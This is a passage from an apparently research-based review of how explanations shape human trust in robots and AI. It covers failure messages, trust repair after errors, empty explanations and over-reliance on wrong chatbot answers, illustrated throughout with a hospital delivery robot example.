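In *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) controlled whether the results matched participants' expectations, so that participants did not create their own disappointment. They built a fake dating site and invited 227 single people in the United States to use it. They told participants that the site normally produced five "Top Picks" for each user, then showed some participants five, some two and some ten. They also gave participants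 a detailed explanation of the matching algorithm, a concise one or none.

Participants who got fewer or more matches than the site had led them to expect trusted the system more, and felt they understood it better, when the explanation was detailed. Concise explanations worked better for those who got the usual five. Penn State's account, *To explain or not*, differs slightly. According to it, a simple explanation was enough for people who got ten matches, and those who got five trusted the system without one. People apparently want a reason even for good surprises, which the lead author had not expected.

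Kizilcec's disappointed learners trusted the system least when they had the most detail, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies added different kinds of detail. Sun and colleagues told people more about how the algorithm worked, while Kizilcec gave them more numbers about their own result. Disappointed people may want a better explanation of the process and have little use for more data about the outcome, but this is a guess from two small studies in very different settings. The dating experiment had only about 25 people in each of its nine conditions, and none of them would get a real date from it.

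In both experiments, people received the explanation together with the result. The trainer can learn something from them about what to say to a person who is already surprised, but much less about how her original slogan helped set up the surprise.

### Whom to blame

People may blame themselves when a system fails. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers behind the dating experiment, thinks that users who get fewer matches than promised may conclude that something is wrong with themselves. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), which examined reactions to chatbot errors, about 12% of responses to a factual error attributed it to the user, and about 11% to the chatbot lacking the right information. For biased answers, people also blamed the chatbot's programming and training data. Complete or lasting distrust appeared in 9% of responses to factual errors and 18% of responses to hallucinations, where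 a chatbot makes something up.

The nurse has another suspect, which is the trainer. The earlier calculation left this out by assuming that she took the slogan as certainly true. Suppose instead that she always thought there was a 10% chance that the trainer had left out something like glass. There are now three possibilities to compare:

| Possibility | Belief before the collision | Chance of hitting a glass door | Belief after the collision |
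|---|---|---|---|
| Competent robot, accurate slogan | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Competent robot, slogan left out glass | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Incompetent robot | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The nurse's confidence in the robot falls to 50% instead of 23%, because she can also blame the trainer. Her suspicion that the trainer left something out rises from 10% to about 42%, assuming that an incompetent robot is no more likely to come with a bad explanation. So a nurse who was already a bit sceptical of the trainer will judge the robot more fairly. This is still a problem for the hospital, which needs her to believe the trainer about fire doors and lifts.

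There is very little evidence on how people divide the blame. Hunsicker and colleagues asked about the algorithm but not about whoever made or described it. Kizilcec's trust score mixes opinions of the grading system with opinions of the other learners, so it can't show which the disappointed people held responsible. Asking people whom they blame is not especially hard. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), a study of course advisers who work with an AI, draws on earlier evidence that people can separately judge a human, an AI and the team they form.

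### When a reason excuses too much

If surprise is what damages trust, it seems to follow that people should be told in advance why a machine might fail. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) provides the classic evidence for this, but also a reason for caution. In three studies, university students looked at slides of terrain around Fort Sill, a US Army post, and said whether they could see a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its answer. According to a 2019 review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, some students had an aid that made half as many errors as people had made in an earlier experiment, while others had one that made twice as many.

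At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. Those who had an explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when their trust was unwarranted.

The porter has the same weakness. Because he expects the robot to hit some glass doors, he hardly counts those collisions against it. This is fair if the robot is as good as he has heard, but suppose it is really incompetent and hits 6 of the next 20 glass doors. He expected about 5, so he has almost no reason to change his mind, and Bayes' rule still leaves him 87% sure that the robot is competent. He would at least notice 15 collisions, since he has a number to compare with. Someone who had heard only that the robot "has trouble with glass" could excuse 15 as easily as 5.

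Researchers disagree about whether explaining errors protects trust. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research on algorithm aversion in which people lost trust after even minor errors, however well the errors were explained, and other work in which an explanation after a mistake failed to rebuild trust. Timing may account for some of the disagreement. Knowing the reason beforehand can change how surprising a failure is, but people who learn it afterwards have already judged the machine and would have to change their minds.

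Hunsicker and colleagues found a different problem with explanations. Half of their participants also saw a bar chart showing how much five factors, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had counted for or against the applicant. When the algorithm's rating was too low, the bars were too low as well, and the researchers hoped this would reveal the error. One chart showed an above-average final grade counting strongly against an applicant whose CV was on the same page.

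The charts did not strengthen the link between wrong ratings and surprise. People who saw them felt that they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale), yet when its rating was wrong, they stayed closer to it than people who had no chart. When the rating was right, the charts made little difference. This test was exploratory, and the experiment tried only one style of chart, so the result may not hold for other kinds of explanation. Reported trust hardly differed between the two groups, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the harm.

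The nurse's surprise at the glass door is harmful because it leads her to think worse of the robot than she should. But surprise is also how people find out that a machine has gone wrong, so an explanation that makes a wrong rating look reasonable takes away the surprise somebody needed to notice the error.

### Changing both the explanation and the failure

No single experiment appears to have followed the whole process, from a simplified explanation to a failure, the surprise, the search for someone to blame and the loss of trust, so the full sequence is an inference from separate studies. Two driving-simulator experiments come closest to testing it.

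The simulator study in *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Beggiato's doctoral dissertation, is the better match for the hospital. It concerned adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and slows it down to stay a safe distance behind the car in front. The sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in. Beggiato divided 51 people into three groups of 17 and gave each group a different description of the system. One description was correct, one was idealised and left out the potential problems, and one warned of additional problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway three times over six weeks, with the same cruise control.

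Trust grew steadily among drivers given the correct description, even though they ran into the system's limits. Drivers given the idealised description trusted the system slightly more at first, but they soon lost that lead. Their trust fell steadily and did not recover.

Drivers in the idealised group did learn from experience. Beggiato gave everyone a visual task to do while driving and used their pace on it to gauge how alert they were to trouble. Correctly informed drivers slowed down on the task when a difficult situation arose. Drivers who knew nothing of the limits did so only after they had met a problem once. By the end, their mental models were close to those of the correctly informed group, but their trust was still falling. People seem to lose more trust in a machine when they discover its limits through its failures than when they are told about them beforehand.

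All the drivers met the same failures, so the study can't show directly how the idealised description would have affected trust if the system had worked perfectly. In *The more you know*, Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2019) also varied whether the system failed. In their second experiment, 47 people sat in a simulated car that drove itself on the motorway. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned partway through and pulled over by itself. Before the drive, some had heard only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. Others had also learned that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and trigger the safe mode.

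After the malfunction, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 on a seven-point scale among drivers who had heard little, but only from 5.75 to 5.67 among those who knew about the glare. Knowing about the malfunction in advance had not significantly lowered trust before the drive, which suggests that honesty need not frighten users off.

Only the better-informed drivers had experienced a malfunction during practice, so familiarity with the car pulling over might have kept them calm even without an explanation. The groups that went through the malfunction had just 11 and 12 members. The researchers also tested the dip in each group separately, which is weaker evidence than directly testing whether one dip was larger than the other.

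The dip also didn't last. Drivers who had heard little were back to 5.55 at the next measurement and ended at 5.96. Beggiato's idealised group never recovered, but they kept meeting new failures over three drives, while Kraus and colleagues gave their drivers one harmless malfunction and then a trouble-free journey. The nurse is more like Beggiato's drivers, since the robot will keep hitting glass doors until somebody fixes it or tells her.

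Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, showed participants a classifier labelling 15 tweets as offensive or not. Depending on the group, the classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and it highlighted the words that had decided the label, random words or nothing. At 76% accuracy, random highlights lowered average trust to 2.2, compared with 2.6 for accurate highlights or none. At 97% and 3%, reported trust did not differ significantly between accurate and random highlights.

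Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people in the 76% group had to cope with two mismatches, the wrong labels and the senseless reasons for them. This result is weak evidence about simplification, though, because random highlights are nonsense, whereas a good slogan is quite plausible. The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than its explanations did. Every group with the 97% version trusted it more than any group with the 76% version, and the groups with the 3% version trusted it least.

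Drivers in Beggiato's third group had heard about problems that never occurred. They started out with less trust in the cruise control than the correctly informed group, but their trust then grew in the same way, so the excess warnings did little lasting harm to it. However, problems the drivers never met began to drop out of their mental models, and by the second drive the drivers were already less alert to them. A porter who moves to a ward without glass doors may likewise need a reminder about the glass when he moves back.

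## What robots say when they fail

So far the trainer has done all the explaining, but the hospital could also program the robot to speak when something goes wrong. After hitting the glass door, it could say "I could not complete my delivery", "I hit the door because my scanner often misses glass", or "Sorry, it won't happen again".

Whoever writes a robot's failure messages has to decide what they are for. A nurse who finds the robot stuck against a door needs to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. The hospital also wants her to keep trusting the robot as much as it deserves. A message that helps with one of these goals may not help with the other.

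### Naming the cause

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, asked what a robot should tell someone who has to get it working again. They simulated a robot that moves objects such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and gave it six kinds of fault, each of which needed a person's help. Seventy online participants watched short animations of the failures and tried to identify the cause and the remedy. Depending on their group, they also read one of these:

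- No explanation.
- The failed action: "Robot could not find the object."
- The failed action and its cause: the object was hidden from view.
- The failed action and the last thing that had worked: the robot had finished scanning the objects around it.
- The failed action, its cause and the last thing that had worked.

The researchers measured how much each person improved over an earlier round without explanations. Messages that gave the cause improved people's diagnoses significantly more than messages that didn't. Compared with no explanation, they also helped people choose the remedy. The fullest message did best, especially for internal faults that the animation didn't show. The experiment did not measure trust.

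In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) adapted these messages for a robot that works far from its users. They analysed 238 sets of responses from people who watched videos of a simulated robot failing to complete an inspection mission at a petrol station. After each video, participants said what had gone wrong and how confident they were, read the robot's explanation, and answered again.

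When the robot gave the cause of its failure, such as a low battery after hard work, people's answers became more accurate. Messages that recounted the mission without giving the cause made people more confident in their answers but no more accurate. In one such message, the robot said it had set off, slowed to a stop and "could not continue on my planned path to my destination". Viewers had just watched this happen, so they learned nothing new from the message.

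Participants who read both the cause and the history trusted the robot most, and significantly more than those who read only about the failed action or the robot's original goal. Robb and colleagues conclude that explanations help rebuild trust after an error, but they measured trust only once, at the end, so they can't show that it fell and then recovered.

Both papers favour explanations that give both the cause of a failure and its history, but their evidence for giving the cause is much stronger. Neither reports that giving both works significantly better than giving the cause alone. If the hospital's robot has time for only one sentence, it should probably say that its scanner missed the glass, and leave out when it left the pharmacy.

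### With a real robot in the room

Nobody in those two studies met a robot, but in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, 54 people solved puzzles with a physical one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. In three of the six puzzles, the robot was made to fail. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or didn't close its gripper far enough to pick one up.

After a mistake, the robot sometimes carried on as if nothing had happened. Sometimes it said "Something might have gone wrong with me", apologised, and invited the person to fix any problem. At other times it apologised and named its exact mistake, and it also corrected the error if it had misplaced or failed to grasp a piece.

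After a misplaced piece or a failed grasp, people trusted the robot more if it admitted a problem than if it stayed silent. An exact diagnosis accompanied by a repair did not earn significantly more trust than a vague admission. After a freeze, nothing the robot said made a significant difference to their trust.

This doesn't contradict Das and colleagues, because people in the experiment could see that a triangle was in the wrong slot. They didn't need a diagnosis, but they couldn't know whether the robot had noticed the mistake unless it said so. A vague admission would be much less useful to a nurse facing a fault in the scanner. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from the exact diagnosis.

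Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 55 people help a physical robot fill a shelf. When the robot couldn't handle an object, it asked for help with varying levels of detail. Its shortest message was "I can't carry the object", followed by "Carry it for me". A longer one added that the object was too heavy for its arm, and the longest also mentioned what it had just done successfully. People had struggled with the short messages in pilot tests, so the researchers also made the robot shake its head and gesture.

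People's success in resolving a failure depended on the type of failure and how detailed the robot's explanation was. Their satisfaction with an explanation also depended on what the robot had told them in earlier rounds. Someone who has already heard a detailed explanation may therefore be satisfied with a short one, but each group had only 11 people.

### Explaining a decision

Sometimes a robot appears to fail when it has decided to do something other than what it was asked. Suppose someone asks a household robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter, and it puts them on the table because someone else is painting the counter. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) asked 162 people to read a story of this kind with four different endings. In one ending, the robot did nothing and gave no explanation. In the other three, it found a substitute for what the user wanted and explained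 itself with varying amounts of detail.

| What the robot explained | Responses calling the explanation helpful | Responses calling the substitute appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the type of conflict | 58% | 48% |
| The reason for the conflict | 83% | 68% |
| The reason for the conflict and for the substitute | 93% | 77% |

When the robot named only the type of conflict, participants said in 45.8% of responses that this was not enough for them to accept what it had done. One participant, who had read that the request conflicted with existing rules, wrote "but what rules? Why?" Trust and satisfaction were significantly higher when the robot gave reasons. Some participants also said they had learned from the reasons what the robot could do and how to word their next request.

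Participants found the substitute more appropriate when the robot explained its decision, although the robot did the same thing each time. But an explanation didn't make every decision acceptable. In one story, a robot that was physically unable to walk the dogs opened the back door to let them out, and 65% of participants considered this inappropriate. In another, the robot cleaned the kitchen counter because it knew the user's routine, which one participant found "creepy". In a follow-up study by Lee and colleagues, 24 people talked to a physical robot about similar stories. Of the eight whose story involved a safety risk, five thought the robot should not attempt its own solution.

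A robot may also have to refuse a request. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting computer game with a robot teammate that refused to help at a crucial moment. Half of the players received the message "I'm busy". The others learned that the robot had to help someone leave the building first. In both cases the robot came back after 30 seconds.

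Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game. The refusal lowered average trust from 8.11 to 4.26 among players who weren't given the reason and from 7.95 to 4.74 among those who were, so the reason seemed to make little difference at first. By the end of the game, trust had recovered to 7.89 among players given the reason but only to 6.21 among the others. A hospital that surveyed its nurses right after an incident could easily miss a delayed benefit like this.

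In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues found that an honest reason can also damage trust further. They sent 44 students on virtual military missions with a partner, a soldier or a four-legged robot. The partner was supposed to guide them around explosives, but on each mission one went off a few metres ahead. In one mission the partner blamed an error ("My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive"). In the other it blamed a choice, saying it had picked the quickest route because they were losing time.

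The students rated the partner's ability, its benevolence (whether it had their interests at heart) and its integrity, each from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
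| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Trust in the partner's benevolence recovered completely when the partner blamed its sensor, but fell further when it said it had made a choice. Surprisingly, trust in its ability also recovered somewhat after the partner admitted that its equipment wasn't good enough. Some students apparently thought of the sensor as separate from the partner, even when the partner was a robot. Whether the partner was human or robot made no significant difference to trust. Since every mission included an explanation, the study can't show how much trust would have recovered without one.

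The robot in the firefighting game had also made a choice, and explaining it helped. But that robot left the player in order to rescue someone else, whereas the partner in the military game put the student in danger to save time. People seem to care what the reason is, and they should, because someone whose partner risks their safety has good grounds to doubt its goodwill. An explanation that hid the risk would lead them to trust the partner too much.

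This is a problem for research on trust repair, which looks for ways to restore trust after a failure. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot had strayed from a person's directions. Blaming external factors repaired trust most effectively, so a hospital that chose its robot's explanations by this standard might have it blame the door.

A made-up excuse can also sound implausible coming from a robot. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) showed 292 Americans a picture of a person or a small robot offering them a cookie, sometimes with two dollars for eating it. The cookies were supposedly left over from a meal with friends. Participants rated this story's plausibility at 5.45 out of 7 for the person and 2.75 for the robot. The less plausible they found it, the less they trusted whoever was offering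 the cookie.

This experiment did not involve a failure. The researchers also measured plausibility without varying it separately, so people who were already suspicious might have doubted both the story and the robot. Still, a hospital robot that explains a collision by saying it was tired is unlikely to reassure anyone.

### Warning in advance

A robot that can tell it is about to fail could explain the problem beforehand instead of afterwards. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches. In the study, 186 people watched videos of a real robot trying to pick up a screw and put it in a tray while an experimenter got in its way. Each person saw three failures, each with a different kind of message.

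In the most basic version, the robot said only that it could not complete its task. In the second, it explained after the failure which step had gone wrong and why, for instance that it couldn't pick up a screw because it couldn't detect one. In the third, it continuously checked the conditions its task required. If one didn't hold, it said so and warned that it wouldn't be able to carry out the next step.

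Average trust was 3.66 out of 7 with the basic message, 4.08 with the explanation afterwards and 4.47 with the warning. The warning also helped more people choose the correct cause of the failure from a list:

| Cause of the failure | Basic message | Explanation afterwards | Warning in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Screw bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

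The messages differed in content as well as timing, so the results don't show that robots should speak early. Only the warning named the underlying cause. "I couldn't pick up a screw because I couldn't detect one" leaves open whether the bin is empty or the camera is broken. A robot that said "the bin is empty" after failing might have done just as well.

People rated the warning's timing as more appropriate, but these ratings seem to have depended partly on content. They also rated the explanation given after the failure as better timed than the basic message, although the robot gave both at the same point. A fair test of timing would use the same words before and after the failure.

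Warnings have a practical advantage that this study couldn't measure, because its participants only watched videos. A nurse who hears a warning in time can open the door. But a robot can only warn people about problems it can detect, and the hospital's robot often can't detect glass, so the hospital would have to mark the glass doors on the robot's map.

Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, tested an explanation given before the robot set off. Sixty people played the video game Snake while supervising a small robot as it crossed a large map on the table next to them. They had to press a button if it entered certain squares, such as those showing comets. Half the participants also heard that the robot was programmed to avoid these squares. The researchers treated attention to the game as a sign of trust, since people who trust a robot don't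 need to keep looking up at it.

On the first two maps, people who had heard the explanation pressed more keys and lost the game less often. By the third map the advantage had disappeared, apparently because the other participants had learned from watching the robot. The explanation did not make people slower to report the robot's errors, and it had no clear effect on the trust they reported in questionnaires. The evidence that the advantage faded is a little shaky, since the differences on individual maps were not quite significant and everyone saw the maps in the same order.

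Like the trainer's slogan, this explanation described what the robot was supposed to do and left out that it might fail. People who heard it and then saw an error rated the robot as malfunctioning significantly more than people who saw no error. Ratings from people who saw an error without hearing the explanation fell in between. An early explanation like this can save people some attention at first, but it also sets a standard that makes any error look like a breakdown. A warning about a specific problem does not have this drawback.

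### Promises and repeated failures

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes some messages that would suit a hospital robot well. In one, the robot says that it made a wrong delivery because of a smudge on its cameras, and that a staff member has cleaned the lens, "so this won't happen again". The risky part of this message is the promise that the error won't recur.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* reviews earlier experiments on what robots say after they fail. In one, a promise to do better increased trust more than a simple explanation of the failure did. In another, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than if it had said nothing. The hospital's robot will encounter more glass doors, so it shouldn't promise to stop hitting them unless someone has fixed the scanner.

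*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) also cites evidence that apologies, explanations and promises all lose their power to restore trust as failures accumulate. In the experiment in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot showed emotion through its face and voice, and apologised when it failed. This made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in the robot's reliability. After one failure, 90% were willing to try again, compared with 63% after two.

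Different failures may make a robot look worse than the same failure repeated. In the puzzle experiment, people who had seen two kinds of failure rated the robot as less intelligent than people who had seen one kind twice. But the gap had closed by the third failure, and trust did not differ significantly at any point.

Telling people what the robot will do next is safer than promising it won't fail. If a robot says "I'll wait at glass doors until someone opens them," a nurse knows what to expect and what she needs to do, and engineers can make sure it's true. The firefighting robot also hinted at what would happen next by saying it had to help someone else *first*. It gave that hint along with its reason for refusing, so the experiment can't show which of them helped trust recover.

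### Explanations written by language models

Designers can't write a message for every possible failure, so some researchers use software to generate them. Das and colleagues trained a small neural network to write explanations from the robot's internal data. They trained it on failures in a kitchen and tested it in an office, where it produced the right explanation 82% of the time on average. It was poor at distinguishing an object that was too far away from one that was too close to others, and these problems need different remedies. In a second study with 41 people, messages from the best version of the network helped people diagnose failures about as well as handwritten ones did.

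More recent systems use large language models, which can also answer questions. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compares three designs for an assistive robot's explanations. Users rated one design highest for satisfaction and trust, which the researchers attributed to its balance of detail and clarity. Most of the differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

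The system in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) gives a language model access to information from the robot's own software and uses it to explain failures in household tasks. It answered every question correctly during a long sequence with a real robot, and its accuracy ranged from 78% to 100% on a more varied set of tests. A model that could process images but had no access to the software's information did considerably worse. Adding a dictionary of unusual terms, such as the name of an IKEA cabinet, raised accuracy on one test from 78.8% to 92.4%.

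The researchers have not yet tested whether these explanations help people or affect their trust. In an early trial, the language model wrongly counted a greenish mug as one of the robot's known objects because the robot's records included a green apple. Listeners will find such mistakes hard to catch because a wrong explanation sounds as fluent as a right one. If the hospital's robot wrongly reports that a dirty lens caused a collision, the nurse will clean the lens and send the robot back towards the glass.

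## When a simple explanation wins trust it has not earned

The slogan probably seems to work until the robot hits something. Staff who have heard that it "stops for anything in its way" walk past it without worrying, and nearly everything they see it do fits what they heard. If the hospital surveyed them before a collision, it might well conclude that the training had worked.

Many experiments on explanations measure whether people trust or follow a system only before anyone finds out that it was wrong. They often find that a simple explanation raises trust, sometimes even when the explanation contains almost no information.

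### Explanations with nothing in them

In a classic psychology experiment, a researcher asked 120 people at a library copying machine for permission to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher mentioned being in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added almost nothing to the request.

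*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether empty explanations would work for software too. Thirty people, all with IT backgrounds, used a mock-up of an app that plans meals for weight loss. They chose meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and at lunch the app recommended a salad. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read about the calories and nutritional values that the app supposedly calculated, and the level of certainty for a recommendation.

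| Explanation | Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | Felt they understood how it processed the data | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Empty | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eiband and colleagues had ten people per group and only describe these results, without testing them statistically. The empty explanations also had some content. One promised "the best result" from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". If the first group never saw that promise, the promise alone could explain some of the salad choices.

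Other experiments show that bad explanations can also lower trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants saw bogus explanations of an AI's predictions, meant to sound plausible without reflecting how the AI worked. They were less likely to follow the AI than participants who saw no explanation. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Too much explanation can have a similar effect. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), people who received full explanations of a software agent's behaviour trusted it less than people who received none. Shorter explanations, which compared what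 the agent did with one alternative, earned more trust than the full ones.

Giving people an explanation isn't enough to raise their trust. The explanation probably also has to sound reasonable and not take too much effort to understand, and the people who found fault with the music recommender's one-feature explanations would presumably agree. Unfortunately, the trainer's slogan easily meets both conditions.

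### Feeling that you understand

Eight people felt they understood the meal app after reading explanations that contained almost no information about it. This looks like an extreme case of what the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. People tend to believe they can explain how things work in much more detail than they can.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. For each of four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how it worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their scores fell. A later estimate puts the effect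 at about half a standard deviation, which is moderate. People overestimated their knowledge less for facts such as capital cities, for the plots of films, and for procedures such as cooking pasta.

The usual explanation is that people know roughly what kind of thing something is and mistake this for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they also confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. Similarly, a nurse who can load the robot and send it to the pharmacy may feel that she knows how it works, even though loading it wouldn't teach her how it detects a door.

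Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. If so, finding a particular gap in their knowledge may not be the only reason people lower their ratings. Struggling to explain one thing could also make them more modest about what they know in general.

The illusion affects AI explanations too. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes research in which people rated their understanding lower once they had to apply what an explanation had taught them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one because they trust the authority of its source, and that easy access to sources such as AI will make such illusions more common. A hospital that asks trainees at the end of training whether they understood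 the robot is therefore asking too early, because staff haven't yet had to use what they learned.

### Hearing more than was said

People also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people in Britain four kinds of explanation for a program that predicted the risk of chronic diseases. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. The researchers chose simple programs so that every explanation would be true.

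For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement but not the second, so the right answer to the second was always "cannot infer". For example, one explanation was a bar chart of how much the program relied on each measurement, such as glucose or body mass index (BMI). Participants had to judge whether increasing someone's BMI and insulin would increase their predicted risk. The chart showed how important each measurement was but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk, so participants could not infer the answer, even though an increase sounds likely.

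Between 50% and 85% of participants were right about the first kind of statement, depending on the explanation. On the second kind, the best figure was 39%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times out of eight on average, although it was the right answer four times.

The bar chart and the coloured map of the program's predictions were the explanations people understood best, but also the ones they over-interpreted most. For the bar chart and for a display of the whole program, people who were misled by the second statement were significantly more confident than people who weren't. Xuan and colleagues did not measure trust. They compared only four explanations, which differed in format as well as content, so their results don't establish that clearer explanations are generally more misleading. Some participants may also have disliked answering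 "cannot infer" because it felt like giving up.

A nurse who hears that the robot "stops for people, beds and trolleys" might assume it also stops for glass doors. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes combining complementary explanations to make such misreadings less likely.

### Agreeing with wrong advice

Misplaced trust does most of its harm when people act on it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 participants, before today's chatbots existed. They decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. An AI that was about as accurate as they were recommended an answer and showed its confidence level. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was usually a set of highlighted words that had led to the AI's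 answer for the reviews, and a short written argument for the logic questions.

Explanations did not significantly improve anyone's overall results. On beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw the reasons for its verdict. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these two effects roughly cancelled out.

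Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, explaining its verdict made people about 5% more accurate. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own, and that people in the study learned after every review whether they had been right. Participants may have seen enough obvious mistakes to stop relying on the AI. Explanations seem most dangerous when people can't easily judge the answer for themselves.

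Chatbots often answer questions of that kind. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer to each from an invented AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to three sources, and some with both.

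| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants often agreed with wrong answers even when the answers came without an explanation or sources, partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's mistakes sounded more plausible than the truth. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When an answer was wrong, participants wanted to ask one 65% of the time if it came without an explanation or sources, compared with 28% if it came with an explanation.

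Sources worked better, reducing agreement with wrong answers and increasing agreement with right ones. They might help less elsewhere, because the sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one. When the answer was wrong, people got the question right only 37% of the time if they opened a source, compared with 24% if they ignored the links.

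Participants were more careful when an explanation contradicted itself. One of Theta's responses, for instance, stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the wrong answers had inconsistent explanations, so the difference could partly reflect those three questions. Still, a short explanation leaves less room for a contradiction, and the trainer's slogan is too short to contain one.

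### Arguments for and against

If an explanation works like a sales pitch, presenting the other side as well might help. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with 125 high school graduates. Each judged an AI's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers chose people who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, and paid them 25 cents for each correct judgment.

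The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which is a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Participants fell into five groups of 25, each of which saw something different:

- The answer alone.
- The answer and the model's full written reasoning.
- The answer and a summary of that reasoning.
- The answer and an argument that it was correct, written afterwards.
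- The answer and arguments both for and against it, also written afterwards.

Palod and colleagues were mainly interested in false trust, which is accepting an output as correct when it is wrong. They measured it like this:

false trust rate = (wrong answers judged correct) / (all answers judged correct)

| What participants saw | False trust rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
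|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
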